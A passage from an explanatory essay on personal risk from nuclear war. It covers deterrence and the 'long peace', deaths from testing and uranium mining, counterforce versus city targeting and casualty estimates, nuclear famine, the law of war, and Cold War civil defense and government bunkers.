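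| Superforecasters in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | Median 0.05% (middle half 0.007% to 0.1%) |

According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Hellman's 2008 call for scientific bodies to study the risk led to a review that Congress ordered. The National Academies published that review as *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), which describes the assessment of risk as "complex and often controversial". It uses unclassified information to compare the strengths and weaknesses of the methods, and offers no yearly risk estimate of its own. Scouras similarly concludes in *Reflections* that no method is a "silver bullet" and that analysts should combine what they learn from each.

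An assessor can still use these numbers by checking whether a conclusion holds across the whole range. In the short-war example, the deterrent makes residents less safe at every median in the table, because its break-even is only 0.003 percent. In the long-war example, residents are safer with the deterrent if the superforecasters are right, and slightly less safe if the specialists are.

### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

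These estimates cover only the danger that nuclear weapons add, but the weapons may also reduce danger by deterring war. Great powers went to war with one another in 1853, 1859, 1866, 1870, 1914 and 1939. At that rate of six wars in the 130 years after 1815, the chance of going 81 years without another would be about 2 percent. Something seems to have changed in 1945, and nuclear weapons are an obvious possible cause. In 1914 governments could hope for a quick victory, but in 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev both knew what a war would do to their countries, and both made concessions to avoid one.

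The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace". But much else changed in 1945, and the political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War, and the winners' satisfaction with the result, would have kept the peace without the bomb. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, studied wars between states since 1823 and found in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out statistically, because very large wars have always come at irregular intervals. This weakens the argument that the long peace shows deterrence works, but it doesn't settle whether fear of nuclear war prevented any particular war.

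Ward Wilson argues on the website Arms Control Wonk (2013) that nuclear deterrence has often failed. He estimates that ordinary deterrence fails perhaps 30 or 40 percent of the time, and he sees no reason to expect people to be much more sensible about nuclear threats. Egypt and Syria attacked nuclear-armed Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. But those attackers wanted limited territory and could reasonably expect that their enemies would not use nuclear weapons over it. These cases show that nuclear weapons do not prevent every attack, but not that they fail to prevent great-power war.

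The war in Ukraine supports the idea that nuclear threats restrain governments. Antony Blinken, then the American secretary of state, said in early 2025 that Washington had been reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons partly because it was concerned that Russia might use nuclear weapons. That caution may have protected people in NATO countries and Russia by helping to prevent a war between them, but it also left Ukrainians with fewer means of defending themselves.

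Nuclear weapons could have a large benefit even if they explain only part of the long peace. Suppose they cut the yearly chance of a war like the Second World War, which killed about 3 percent of humanity, by one percentage point. That would lower an average person's yearly risk of death by 3 in 10,000. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.25 percent, the specialists' median estimate, such a war would have to kill 12 percent of humanity to cancel the benefit. At the superforecasters' median, it would have to kill 60 percent. If the weapons reduce the chance of a world war by only a tenth as much, these thresholds fall to 1.2 and 6 percent.

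### What people have paid while deterrence held

Nuclear arsenals have also killed people without a war. Between 1951 and 1962 the United States exploded about 100 nuclear devices in the open air in Nevada. Winds carried radioactive iodine to pastures across the country. Cows ate the grass, and the iodine collected in the thyroid glands of children who drank the milk. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that this fallout would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 cases of thyroid cancer, with a central estimate of about 49,000, though most patients survive the disease.

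Other radiation from fallout was deadlier. Researchers at the institute later estimated that external exposure to fallout from tests in Nevada and abroad might cause about 22,000 cancers in the United States, half of them fatal. Doctors cannot tell which cancers fallout caused, since about 60 million of the Americans alive in 1952 would get cancer anyway. Averaged over the lifetimes of all Americans alive in 1952, 11,000 deaths is a yearly risk of about 1 in a million per person, which HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

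Some people faced far more danger than that average. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and it covered inhabited islands with fallout. Researchers from the same institute estimated in 2010 that testing in the Marshall Islands would cause about 170 extra cancers among some 25,000 islanders. For the 82 people who had been on Rongelap and Ailinginae, two of the worst-hit atolls, they attributed more than half of all cancers to the fallout.

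The miners who dug the uranium fared worse than most people downwind. The American government was the only legal buyer until 1971. Radon gas built up in poorly ventilated mines on the Colorado Plateau. Federal researchers followed 3,238 white miners and found 371 lung cancer deaths, where they would have expected about 64. In a smaller, mostly Navajo group, they found 34 where they expected 10. The 307 extra deaths in the larger group amount to more than 9 percent of the men. Even spread over 40 years, that is over 2 in 1,000 a year, more than double the highest risk HSE accepts for any worker.

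Accidents with the weapons themselves have killed far fewer people, mostly aircrew. The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two hydrogen bombs completed most of the steps needed to explode before a single switch stopped it. In 1968 another B-52 crashed near an American base in Greenland and contaminated nearly 250,000 cubic feet of ice and snow, according to Common Dreams (2016). Rowan explains in *A Perfect Record* that it is hard to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion because none has happened and human error is difficult to model.

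Most of this harm is in the past. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the open air, and China carried out the last such test in 1980. Judging whether deterrence has been worthwhile since 1945 requires counting these deaths, but only future harm is relevant to deciding whether to keep an existing arsenal. That harm is much smaller unless governments resume open-air testing.

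Congress began compensating some of the victims in 1990. The program had paid more than $2.5 billion when it lapsed in 2024. A law signed on July 4, 2025 revived it and raised the payment for most eligible people to $100,000. It covers uranium workers employed as late as 1990 and, for the first time, people who lived downwind of the first nuclear test, in New Mexico in 1945. It also covers people exposed to waste from bomb production in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply. The law leaves out people downwind in Montana, although the National Cancer Institute's 1997 study found some of the highest thyroid doses in the country there.

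## Counting who dies if the targets are weapons and if they are cities

A person's yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war is the chance of war that year multiplied by the share of people it would kill. That share depends heavily on where each side aims its warheads. Since 1960, American planners have moved from a plan that included cities toward one that officially avoids them. Civilians would still die in very large numbers, and some strategists think the change made war more likely.

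### From the first war plan to the present policy

In December 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower approved the first American plan for an all-out nuclear war, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The plan had two goals, which the American headquarters in the Pacific copied into its own orders (CINCPAC, 1961). The goals were to destroy the communist countries' nuclear forces and centers of government, and to destroy enough of their main cities and industries to end their ability to fight.

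The plan covered 3,729 targets in the Soviet Union, China, North Korea and Eastern Europe, and Rudolf notes that four-fifths of them were military. Aiming mostly at military targets did little to spare civilians. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff expected the full attack to kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China and more than two million in Poland, which had Soviet air defenses. These figures were too low because the planners left out fire and radiation, which they found hard to calculate.

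The plan assigned a Russian city the size of Nagasaki three 80-kiloton weapons, which together had twelve times the power of the bomb that devastated Nagasaki. Eisenhower reportedly said the plan frightened the devil out of him, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University.

Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, looked for an alternative. In a speech at the University of Michigan in June 1962, he proposed that in a nuclear war the United States should try to destroy the enemy's forces and not its civilians, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. This "no cities" policy was an early official case for city avoidance, but McNamara soon moved away from it. Destroying an enemy's forces takes far more warheads than destroying its cities, so the Air Force could use the policy to argue for ever more missiles.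 The policy also looked to Moscow like preparation for a first strike.

By 1964 McNamara was describing deterrence as "assured destruction", meaning the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population, or roughly 50 million people, and destroy half of Soviet industry. Payne (2023), in *The Rejection of Intentional Population Targeting for "Tripolar" Deterrence*, points out that McNamara used this as a standard for how many weapons were enough, and said less openly that a president might use them differently in a war. The war plan changed more slowly than the speeches, and the first version revised under McNamara was still massively destructive, according to the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007).

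In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger introduced limited options, including strikes on a small number of military targets. His main concern was that few people in Moscow would believe an American president would destroy Soviet cities to defend West Germany, since Soviet missiles would then destroy American cities. The Pentagon's new guidance ruled out targeting the civilian population "per se" and told planners not to aim at residential buildings. They could still aim at economic targets that the Soviet Union would need in order to recover from a war, many of which were in cities.

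President Jimmy Carter took the argument about credibility further in July 1980 with Presidential Directive 59. His officials had concluded that Soviet leaders most valued their military forces, the hardened shelters that protected their command centers, and their own lives. Because a ruler who could accept the deaths of millions of citizens might still fear his own, the leaders and their bunkers became important targets.

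British officials made a similar change when planning their Trident missile submarines, shifting their targets from Soviet cities to the "sources of Soviet state power". Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, describes the problems with such targets in *Is Nuclear Deterrence Ethical and Legal?*. If the strikes destroy the enemy government, nobody may be left to end the war. Leaders who trust their bunkers may not be deterred. And because of where these targets are, the strikes would still kill large numbers of ordinary Russians. An attack on a government therefore puts the residents of its capital in great danger, whether or not anyone intends to kill them.

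Official US policy on targeting civilians has been consistent in recent decades. The Obama administration said in 2013 that the United States would not intentionally target civilian populations, and the first Trump administration repeated this in 2020. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review calls it longstanding policy "to not purposefully threaten civilian populations or objects". The Pentagon's current review of nuclear strategy could change the wording.

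Planners appear to have taken the policy seriously. Payne, who has worked on nuclear planning at the Pentagon, insists that it is not just for show. He quotes General Bernard Rogers, NATO's commander in the 1980s: "I will not fire a nuclear weapon into a city." Rogers also said he would not strike military targets near cities if doing so would kill a large percentage of civilians.

### How the estimates of deaths grew

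When Schlesinger presented his limited options to the Senate in March 1974, he said that a Soviet attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986) says he never explained where the numbers came from. In September he presented a computer estimate that about 800,000 civilians would die if a one-megaton warhead hit each of the 1,054 U.S. missile silos and Americans made full use of extensive civil defenses.

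Several senators were skeptical and asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the work. Its panel of experts concluded that the estimates were much too low. The Pentagon had modeled an attack too weak to destroy as many missiles as possible. It had also assumed that people in cities knew where their shelters were and would find 30 days of supplies inside.

Sidney Drell, a physicist on the panel, and Frank von Hippel described the Pentagon's second casualty estimate in *Limited Nuclear War*, in Scientific American. Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo would kill 5.6 million people, seven times the earlier figure, and destroy only 42 percent of the silos. Two three-megaton warheads on each would destroy 80 percent and kill 18.3 million. An attack that also hit bomber and submarine bases would kill 16.3 million. Even after the heaviest attack on the silos, more than 200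 land-based missiles would survive, along with the submarines at sea. Drell and von Hippel concluded that any strike that did serious damage to American forces would kill millions.

In a broader review, *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), OTA then compared several government studies of an attack on silos, bomber bases and submarine bases, and found estimates from 2 million to 22 million deaths. In its chapter on such attacks, available from Atomic Archive, OTA attributes most of the range to assumptions about shelter. The estimate was 22 million deaths if people had only the protection of everyday life, 14 million if they used the shelters that existed near them, and 2 million if everyone reached a good fallout shelter. OTA considered any estimate below 8 to 10 million quite optimistic.

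These numbers are much smaller than OTA's range for a large attack on military and economic targets, which was 70 million to 160 million American deaths. Analysts estimated that also targeting the population would kill another 20 to 30 million people on each side. A large attack that did not target the population would have killed 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population. Leaving people off the target list would therefore have reduced Soviet deaths by between a sixth and a third. Most of the people who would have died in an attack that targeted the population would have died anyway, because they lived near factories and military headquarters.

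Daugherty and colleagues at Princeton built their own model because nearly all earlier calculations had come from the government. They compared three attacks of about 100 one-megaton warheads, aimed at the centers of the largest American cities, at important military factories, or at nuclear bases and command posts. They estimated that attacking the factories would kill nearly as many people as attacking the city centers, and that attacking the nuclear targets could kill more than 10 million. The death tolls depended on how they modeled fire. The usual method scales up the death rates at Hiroshima by the strength of the blast. A newer model, which assumed that a much larger bomb would start a single huge fire that few people could escape, gave death tolls 1.5 to 4 times as high.

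Daugherty and colleagues also modeled a full attack on American nuclear forces, with almost 3,000 warheads on 1,215 targets, and estimated 13 to 34 million deaths. The range covers different winds, both fire models and several assumptions about how much radiation a person can survive. They explain that the Pentagon's 1975 figures were lower partly because its analysts left out cancer deaths and many targets, including command posts and weapons depots. The attack they modeled also leaves out the civilian airports where bombers might disperse in a crisis, many of them near large cities.

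Philippe's simulation of an attack on today's silos models the weather in the most detail. It assumes one 800-kiloton warhead at each of the 450 silos, follows the fallout for 48 hours and adds up four days of radiation. With the actual winds of 2021, an attack on July 1 would have killed 340,000 people and one on December 2 would have killed 4.6 million. The average of 1.4 million is far below the estimates from the 1980s, mainly because the attack is much smaller. Philippe's attack hits only the silos, with a total yield of 360 megatons, while Daugherty and colleagues used more than 1,100 megatons on the missile fields alone.

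Scientific American (2023) noted in a press release that Philippe's article was not peer reviewed. The article's estimated death toll is probably too low, because the model counts only deaths from acute radiation and includes only four days of exposure. Drell and von Hippel calculated that where fallout arrives ten hours after an explosion, 40 percent of the remaining dose is still to come after four days.

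| Estimate | Attack on the United States | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, September 1974 | One warhead on each of 1,054 silos | 0.8 million |
| Pentagon, July 1975 | Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 3.2 to 16.3 million |
| OTA, 1979 | Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | 2 to 22 million |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | 1,215 nuclear targets, almost 3,000 warheads | 13 to 34 million |
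| Philippe, 2023 | One warhead on each of 450 silos | 0.34 to 4.6 million |
| OTA, 1979 | Large attack on military and economic targets | 70 to 160 million |

Payne uses a different comparison to show that targeting matters. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that favored smaller arsenals, estimated that up to 192 weapons aimed at cities could cause nearly 60 million casualties in an exchange with Russia, while about 1,300 weapons aimed at military forces would cause 11 to 17 million. That is more than 300,000 casualties per weapon aimed at cities and 8,500 to 13,000 per weapon aimed at military forces. Payne is right that the difference could be tens of millions of lives, but Daugherty and colleagues are also right that it shrinks as an attack on military forces includes more bases, headquarters and factories.

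### Why strikes on weapons kill civilians

An attacker can destroy a missile silo with a burst at the surface or at low altitude. The surface burst needs less precision, so an attacker who cares most about destroying the missile has a reason to choose it, even though it can kill four times as many people through fallout.

Who is in danger then depends on the wind. In 1976 there were 150 silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri. Scientific American described what would happen if two one-megaton warheads exploded at ground level at each silo. With an average wind of 20 miles per hour, the fallout would be lethal to people indoors as far as the Illinois-Indiana border. At 60 miles per hour, the lethal zone would reach Virginia. Rain can also wash fallout from the cloud and make one town far more dangerous than the next. Nobody could forecast these patterns accurately enough to tell people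 which way to evacuate.

Bomber and submarine bases endanger civilians mainly because some are near cities. In the late 1970s, more than 600,000 people lived close enough to Mather Air Force Base, near Sacramento, to be at risk from the immediate effects of an attack. More than 200,000 faced the same risk around the submarine base near Charleston. An attacker trying to destroy bombers as they take off would detonate warheads in the air around the runway. Daugherty and colleagues assumed 14 such explosions around each base and estimated that everyone within about 13 to 17 kilometers of the base's center would die.

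The United States could move some targets away from cities. Its missile silos are already in thinly populated areas, and supporters of the "great sponge" idea argue that warheads used on the silos cannot hit cities.

Missile silos can draw warheads away from cities only if the enemy is short of warheads. Under New START's limit, Russia could have fired two at every silo and still had 650 left, more than three times as many as the 2001 estimate assumed would cause nearly 60 million casualties. The silos cannot protect Chicago from a government determined to destroy it, but they may help deter one that hopes to win by disarming the United States. Without them, such a government would have only a few bomber and submarine bases and the command system to hit on American soil, and an attack might look much easier.

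China has been building three large silo fields near the cities of Yumen, Hami and Ordos. Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, expect US war plans to assign one or two warheads to each silo. People downwind would then face the same kind of danger as people downwind of the silo fields in Montana.

### Famine in countries that are not at war

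Fallout is worst near the explosions, but smoke could kill people on other continents. A burning city can send soot high into the atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot absorbs sunlight for years, which cools the ground below and makes crops fail.

In 2022 an international team combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. If India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-size weapons on urban targets, 27 million people would die directly and another 255 million would have no food by the end of the second year. With 500 weapons of 100 kilotons each, 164 million would die directly and 2.5 billion would have no food. In a war among the United States, Russia and their allies with 4,400 weapons of that size, about 360 million would die directly and 5.3 billion would have no food.

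Most of the people who starved would live in countries that had not fought. The largest war modeled involves attacks on seven countries, which had about 2.1 billion people in 2010, the year of the population data. Even if everyone in those countries starved, more than three billion of the deaths would be elsewhere. If the risk were the same everywhere, a person in a neutral country would have roughly an 80 percent chance of starving. A 0.1 percent yearly chance of such a war would then add about 80 in 100,000 to that person's yearly risk of death, eight times the limit that Britain's safety regulator sets for the public.

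Each step of this estimate is uncertain. The team assumed that countries would stop trading food, that they would feed people half of the grain they now give to animals, and that each would distribute its food to keep as many people alive as possible. The death toll would be lower if some trade continued and higher if order broke down within countries. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) lists many other unknowns, including how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Its committee did no modeling of its own and gave no death toll.

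Ross reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons generally doubt it. Ross thinks the weapons laboratories have an institutional interest in the answer. Both groups largely agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much would get there. A United Nations panel is expected to publish an assessment in 2027.

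The choice of targets affects famine deaths at least as much as direct deaths. A warhead would burn far more in a city or an oil refinery than at a silo in open prairie. If the famine models are even partly right, people in neutral countries have the most to gain from sparing cities. The models may also give a government a reason not to strike first, because the smoke from its enemy's cities could starve its own people.

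### The law on targeting civilians

Two principles of the law of war matter most for nuclear targeting. The first, distinction, is that an attacker may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians. The second, proportionality, is that an attack must not cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. Intentional attacks on cities violate distinction, and Payne argues that they would almost certainly violate proportionality as well.

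Governments wrote stricter rules in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which forbids indiscriminate attacks. Britain and the United States insisted that the new rules did not apply to nuclear weapons, though Freedman finds nothing in the text to support this. The International Court of Justice left some doubt in 1996 about cases in which a state's survival is at stake. American policy nevertheless accepts the older principles, and since 2013 all American nuclear plans have had to be consistent with them.

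The government can still get around the restriction. In the 2022 review, the United States promises not to target civilians intentionally "in violation of" the law of armed conflict, so what the promise rules out depends on how the government reads that law. Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilians, for example, but the United States never ratified it. Rudolf adds that American planners define military objectives very broadly, and that the case for lawful nuclear strikes leaves out fallout and the combined effect of many explosions.

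Proportionality is hard to apply to silos. By the Pentagon's 1975 figures, a Soviet attack would have killed about 12,600 civilians for each silo it destroyed. A lawyer could defend that toll if the missile inside was about to destroy a city, but not if it had already been launched. Drell and von Hippel made a similar point about the military value of such a strike, since the silo might be empty when a warhead arrived. The legal case for hitting a silo is therefore strongest for a first strike, which is also the most dangerous kind in a crisis.

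### Whether aiming at weapons makes people safer

Supporters of counterforce believe it makes war both less likely and less deadly. Payne argues that authoritarian leaders care more about their armed forces and their hold on power than about their people, so a threat to cities may not deter them. Such a threat is also hard to believe when the United States makes it on behalf of an ally. He rejects the claim that counterforce is destabilizing, because the United States has openly followed this policy for more than four decades and deterrence appears to have held throughout. He adds that American leaders have repeatedly said they do not aim to disarm Russia and have limited their forces accordingly.

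The four decades are weak evidence for the same reason that the 81 years without nuclear war are. It is also unclear whether rivals accept American assurances. Rudolf describes a debate in Washington about a "counterforce revolution", in which better sensors, accurate conventional weapons, cyberattacks and submarine hunting make it easier to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces.

One of critics' two main concerns about counterforce is that it creates fear of a disarming strike. In 1976 about 75 percent of Soviet deterrent power was in land-based missiles, compared with 25 percent of American deterrent power. Drell and von Hippel warned that if American missiles became accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, Soviet leaders in a crisis might fire first or launch on the first sign of an attack.

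The other concern is that leaders may be more willing to start a nuclear war if they think they can limit it. Freedman does not object to having limited options, and he would prefer restraint if deterrence failed. But he thinks that the more governments dwell on these options beforehand, the less an adversary may fear a war. He would rather people kept closely associating nuclear weapons with mass death. He also expects them to do so whatever planners write, which suggests that limited options may do less harm than he fears.

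An individual's risk depends on the product of the two effects, but also on whose deaths they are. American targeting mostly affects who dies in Russia, so a policy of sparing Russian cities protects Americans only if Russia spares American cities too, as McNamara hoped, or if American strikes destroy Russian weapons before Russia can fire them. Judging by the Pentagon's 1975 figures, the strikes would probably not destroy enough of them.

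Suppose both sides agree to avoid cities, and an attack on American nuclear forces would kill 14 million people, OTA's estimate with the shelters of the time. Without that agreement, suppose a war would kill 115 million, the middle of OTA's range for a large attack. Avoiding cities would then cut the deaths in each war by a factor of about eight, so Americans would be safer unless it also made war more than eight times as likely. But a limited war could spread to cities, and this eightfold margin shrinks quickly as that becomes more likely.

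| Chance that a limited war spreads to cities | Average American deaths | Residents are safer unless war becomes more likely by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 million | 8.2 |
| 25% | 39 million | 2.9 |
| 50% | 65 million | 1.8 |
| 75% | 90 million | 1.3 |

If Payne is right that counterforce deters better, it makes residents safer in every row of the table. If critics are right that it makes war more likely, whether residents are worse off depends on the size of the increase. Starting from the specialists' median of 0.25 percent a year, and assuming an even chance that a limited war would spread, counterforce would have to raise the yearly chance of war above about 0.45 percent to leave residents worse off.

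No one has measured this effect, but an increase of that size is plausible. In Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, giving leaders more time to check an alarm cut the median chance of war by two-thirds. A counterforce threat that took away a similar amount of time might triple the chance of an accidental war, enough to outweigh the benefit in all but the first row. Because the model rests on guesses, this is a reason for concern but doesn't establish that the risk would rise that much.

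The chance that a limited war would spread is just as uncertain. Once one side has used a nuclear weapon, the war stays limited only if both sides choose restraint, and they may have to do so with damaged communications and millions already dead. OTA found that no government could predict the results of even a limited attack with any confidence.

A government can avoid targeting cities without threatening missile silos, although defenders and critics of counterforce often treat the two as one policy. Drell and von Hippel suggested an airfield, a naval base or a storage depot as the target of a small nuclear response. Aiming at such targets would give an enemy less reason to fear losing its missiles, and a government could still choose those farthest from large populations. In 1974 the political scientist Bruce Russett similarly proposed threatening an enemy's combatants in a way that would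 respect distinction and proportionality. Such threats might frighten an adversary less, which could make war more likely. Residents would benefit only if the reduction in deaths during a war outweighed any increase in the chance of war.

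## Checking who is sheltered, the government or the population

The share of people a nuclear war would kill depends on where the warheads land and how well people are protected. Governments can lower that share through civil defense, which includes shelters, evacuation, warning and supplies for the population. They can also spend money on continuity of government, the plans and bunkers that keep officials working through an attack. During the Cold War, the United States and Britain did much more for their officials than for everyone else, while Switzerland built shelters for nearly all its residents.

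### American shelters and American bunkers

In April 1957 President Eisenhower's National Security Council ordered several studies of whether the federal government should build shelters. One went to the Security Resources Panel, a committee of outside experts under H. Rowan Gaither. Its report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), put the safety of American bombers and missiles first. It also recommended a nationwide system of fallout shelters, but not blast shelters.

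Leo Hoegh, who ran the federal civil defense agency, supported the shelters when the council debated them. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council*, he compared their $22.5 billion cost with the $40 billion the country spent on its military each year. The shelters would have cost about $130 per American. Hoegh thought they would also strengthen deterrence, because an enemy would see that the United States could survive an attack and was ready to retaliate.

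Opponents of the shelter program wanted to spend limited money on measures that might prevent an attack, which shelters would not do. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, replied that a war might happen anyway, and that survivors would be demoralized to find that their government had built no shelters. Eisenhower did not fund the program. In 1958 his administration offered households advice and left them to build their own shelters.

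The government was already building shelters for itself, as Garrett Graff describes in *Raven Rock* (2017), a history of American continuity-of-government plans. The Pentagon opened an underground command post at Raven Rock Mountain, Pennsylvania, in 1953, and civilian departments had a similar site at Mount Weather, Virginia. Around 1960 workers built a bunker for Congress, with beds for about 1,100 people, under the Greenbrier, a luxury hotel in West Virginia. The public learned of the bunker only in 1992, from the Washington Post. Places were scarce even for officials' families. Chief Justice Earl Warren reportedly handed back his evacuation pass when he learned there was none for his wife.

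These bunkers could also protect people outside them. An enemy might be tempted to attack if a few warheads on Washington could leave nobody able to order retaliation. After an attack, surviving leaders could negotiate an end to the war and organize relief. But leaders who expect to survive may take more risks. American officials worried that Soviet leaders would do this, which is partly why President Carter made their bunkers important targets in 1980.

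Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) made the best-known case for sheltering the general population. Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. He listed possible wars that would kill anywhere from 2 million to 160 million Americans and estimated how long the economy would take to recover from each. He argued that a government should care a great deal which of these wars occurred, though people often talked as if a nuclear war would kill everybody. He also thought civil defense would make the American promise to defend Western Europe more believable, since more Americans could survive Soviet retaliation.

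In July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy asked Congress for an extra $207 million for civil defense, a little over a dollar per American. The money would pay to find space in existing buildings, mark it as fallout shelter and stock it with food and water. The next year he asked for nearly $700 million, mostly to help schools, hospitals and other institutions build shelters, but Congress approved less than a fifth of it. The search eventually found space for more than 100 million people, but much of it never received supplies.

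The Cuban missile crisis tested the program a year after it began. When Kennedy was considering an invasion of Cuba, he asked whether the government could first evacuate the cities within range of the Soviet missiles. His civil defense chief, Steuart Pittman, told him that about 92 million people lived within range and that existing buildings could shelter about 40 million.

Planners returned to evacuation in the late 1970s. In the early 1950s they had expected several hours' warning of Soviet bombers, but missiles would arrive within about half an hour. The new plans therefore depended on a crisis lasting days, during which about 150 million people would leave some 400 likely target areas for small towns. President Reagan proposed spending $4.2 billion on civil defense over seven years, or about $18 per American. Congress refused most of the money, and many local governments refused to take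 part. Cambridge, Massachusetts, sent its residents a booklet on the effects of nuclear war instead of an evacuation plan.

Two declassified directives by President Carter set a more ambitious goal for protecting the government than for protecting the population. In September 1978 he ordered a civil defense program that would help more Americans survive but would not try to match the Soviet one. In June 1980 he ordered improvements to ensure that the presidency could survive a nuclear war and keep control of the armed forces.

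### Britain, Switzerland and the Soviet Union

In 1955 a secret British study, the Strath report, estimated that ten hydrogen bombs would kill 12 million people in Britain. It called for a shelter program, which ministers decided the country could not afford. They did build a headquarters in an old stone quarry at Corsham, in Wiltshire, where about 4,000 officials and staff, roughly one Briton in 13,000, could live underground while they ran what was left of the country.

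In the 1970s the government wrote a booklet for the rest of the population, *Protect and Survive*. It planned to deliver the booklet only when war seemed close, but newspapers found out and it went on sale in 1980 for 50 pence. *Protect and Survive* told families to choose a room far from the outside walls, lean doors against an inner wall, cover them with bags of earth and shelter there for up to two weeks. At the time, Britain spent less than a pound per person each year on civil defense.

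The historian E. P. Thompson replied in the pamphlet *Protest and Survive* that such advice made nuclear war seem acceptable. The journalist Duncan Campbell argued in *War Plan UK* (1982) that the plans were meant more to control the population than to keep people alive. In 1983 the British Medical Association concluded that the health service could not cope with the casualties from even one large weapon used on a city. Officials answered that many people would be far enough from the explosions to survive if they avoided the fallout. They were right about the fallout, but the booklet could do little for people in the cities. In 1982 the government cancelled a national civil defense exercise because too many local councils refused to join.

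Since the 1960s, by contrast, Swiss law has required owners of new buildings to include a shelter or pay toward a public one. By 2006 Switzerland had about 8.6 million shelter places for 7.5 million residents. Building, maintaining and dismantling shelters cost about 167 million francs that year, or about 22 francs per resident, and private owners paid more than three-quarters of it. The ministers also have their own bunker in the Alps.

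The Soviet Union spent more than the United States on civil defense, but it too favored its leaders. Its civil defense organization had more than 100,000 full-time staff, according to OTA's 1979 study. The CIA estimated in 1978 that Soviet blast shelters could hold nearly all of the country's roughly 110,000 leaders, but perhaps only 10 to 20 percent of its city residents.

### What shelter and evacuation would change

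OTA estimated that giving everyone good fallout shelters would reduce deaths in an attack on American nuclear bases from 22 million to 2 million. It found that evacuation could also save many lives if people had time to find or build shelters where they were going, and if the enemy attacked the cities they had left without adding their new locations to its targets. Evacuation costs far less per person than blast shelters, but OTA called moving that many people "a staggering logistics problem".

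Shelter also has to last beyond the first weeks. People would need food, water, medicine, sanitation and protection from one another, then enough supplies and organization to survive until farms and factories were working again. OTA concluded overall that shelter and evacuation could save lives, but that a program to provide them would not necessarily work. Its success would depend partly on the enemy's choice of targets and on "sheer luck".

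### The argument over shelters

Supporters say that shelters save lives cheaply. Suppose the Gaither committee's shelters had lasted 30 years and would have saved 20 million people in an attack on American bases, the difference between OTA's highest and lowest estimates. If the chance of such an attack were 0.05 percent a year, the superforecasters' median for a nuclear war that kills more than 10 million people, the shelters would have saved an average of 10,000 lives a year, at $75,000 per life in 1950s money. That is about $690,000 in 2020 dollars, at the rate War Room, an online journal of the U.S. Army War College, uses to convert $25 billion from that time into $229 billion. American regulators accept costs of around $10 million to save a life, so the shelters would have been good value even if they had worked only a tenth as well.

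Critics reply that the shelters would fail in a large attack. A fallout shelter gives little protection against blast, and people inside one could suffocate or overheat if the city above them burned. This objection is strong for big cities but weaker elsewhere. *Civil Defense Home Shelters* argues for a national system of home fallout shelters because they could save people in low-risk areas who would otherwise die if deterrence failed. People in a small Nebraska town that is not downwind of any missile silos might need only thick walls and two weeks of food.

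A more serious worry is that shelters could make war more likely. A government that expects its people to survive may take more risks, and its rival may suspect that it is preparing to strike first. Hoegh and Kahn both counted on part of this effect, since they wanted Moscow to think the United States was more willing to fight. Whether residents gain depends on how much shelters are likely to raise the chance of war. If shelters cut deaths from 22 million to 2 million, residents would be safer unless war became more than eleven times as likely. If shelters saved only one in five of the people who would otherwise die in a larger war, a 25 percent rise in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

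Kennedy's question about evacuation suggests that the worry is reasonable, because he asked it while deciding whether to invade. But he had many other reasons not to invade, and we cannot tell from one conversation how much influence better shelters would have had on his decision. Evacuation is probably more dangerous in a crisis than permanent shelters. It takes days and everybody can see it, so a rival that feared an attack might fire before the cities were empty. Permanent shelters do not send such a sudden signal. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so its shelters could hardly look like preparation for a nuclear first strike.

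Critics also say that civil defense reassures people without protecting them. In 1981 Thomas K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told the journalist Robert Scheer that people could survive by digging a hole and covering it with doors and earth, and that with "enough shovels" everybody would make it. This was absurd for anyone near a target. But a government can give useful advice about fallout without promising that everyone will survive. Staying indoors for the first few days requires almost no spending and would save many people outside the blast area.

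### Leaving cities undefended on purpose

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 went further than neglecting shelters, because the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to defend most of its own population against the other's missiles.

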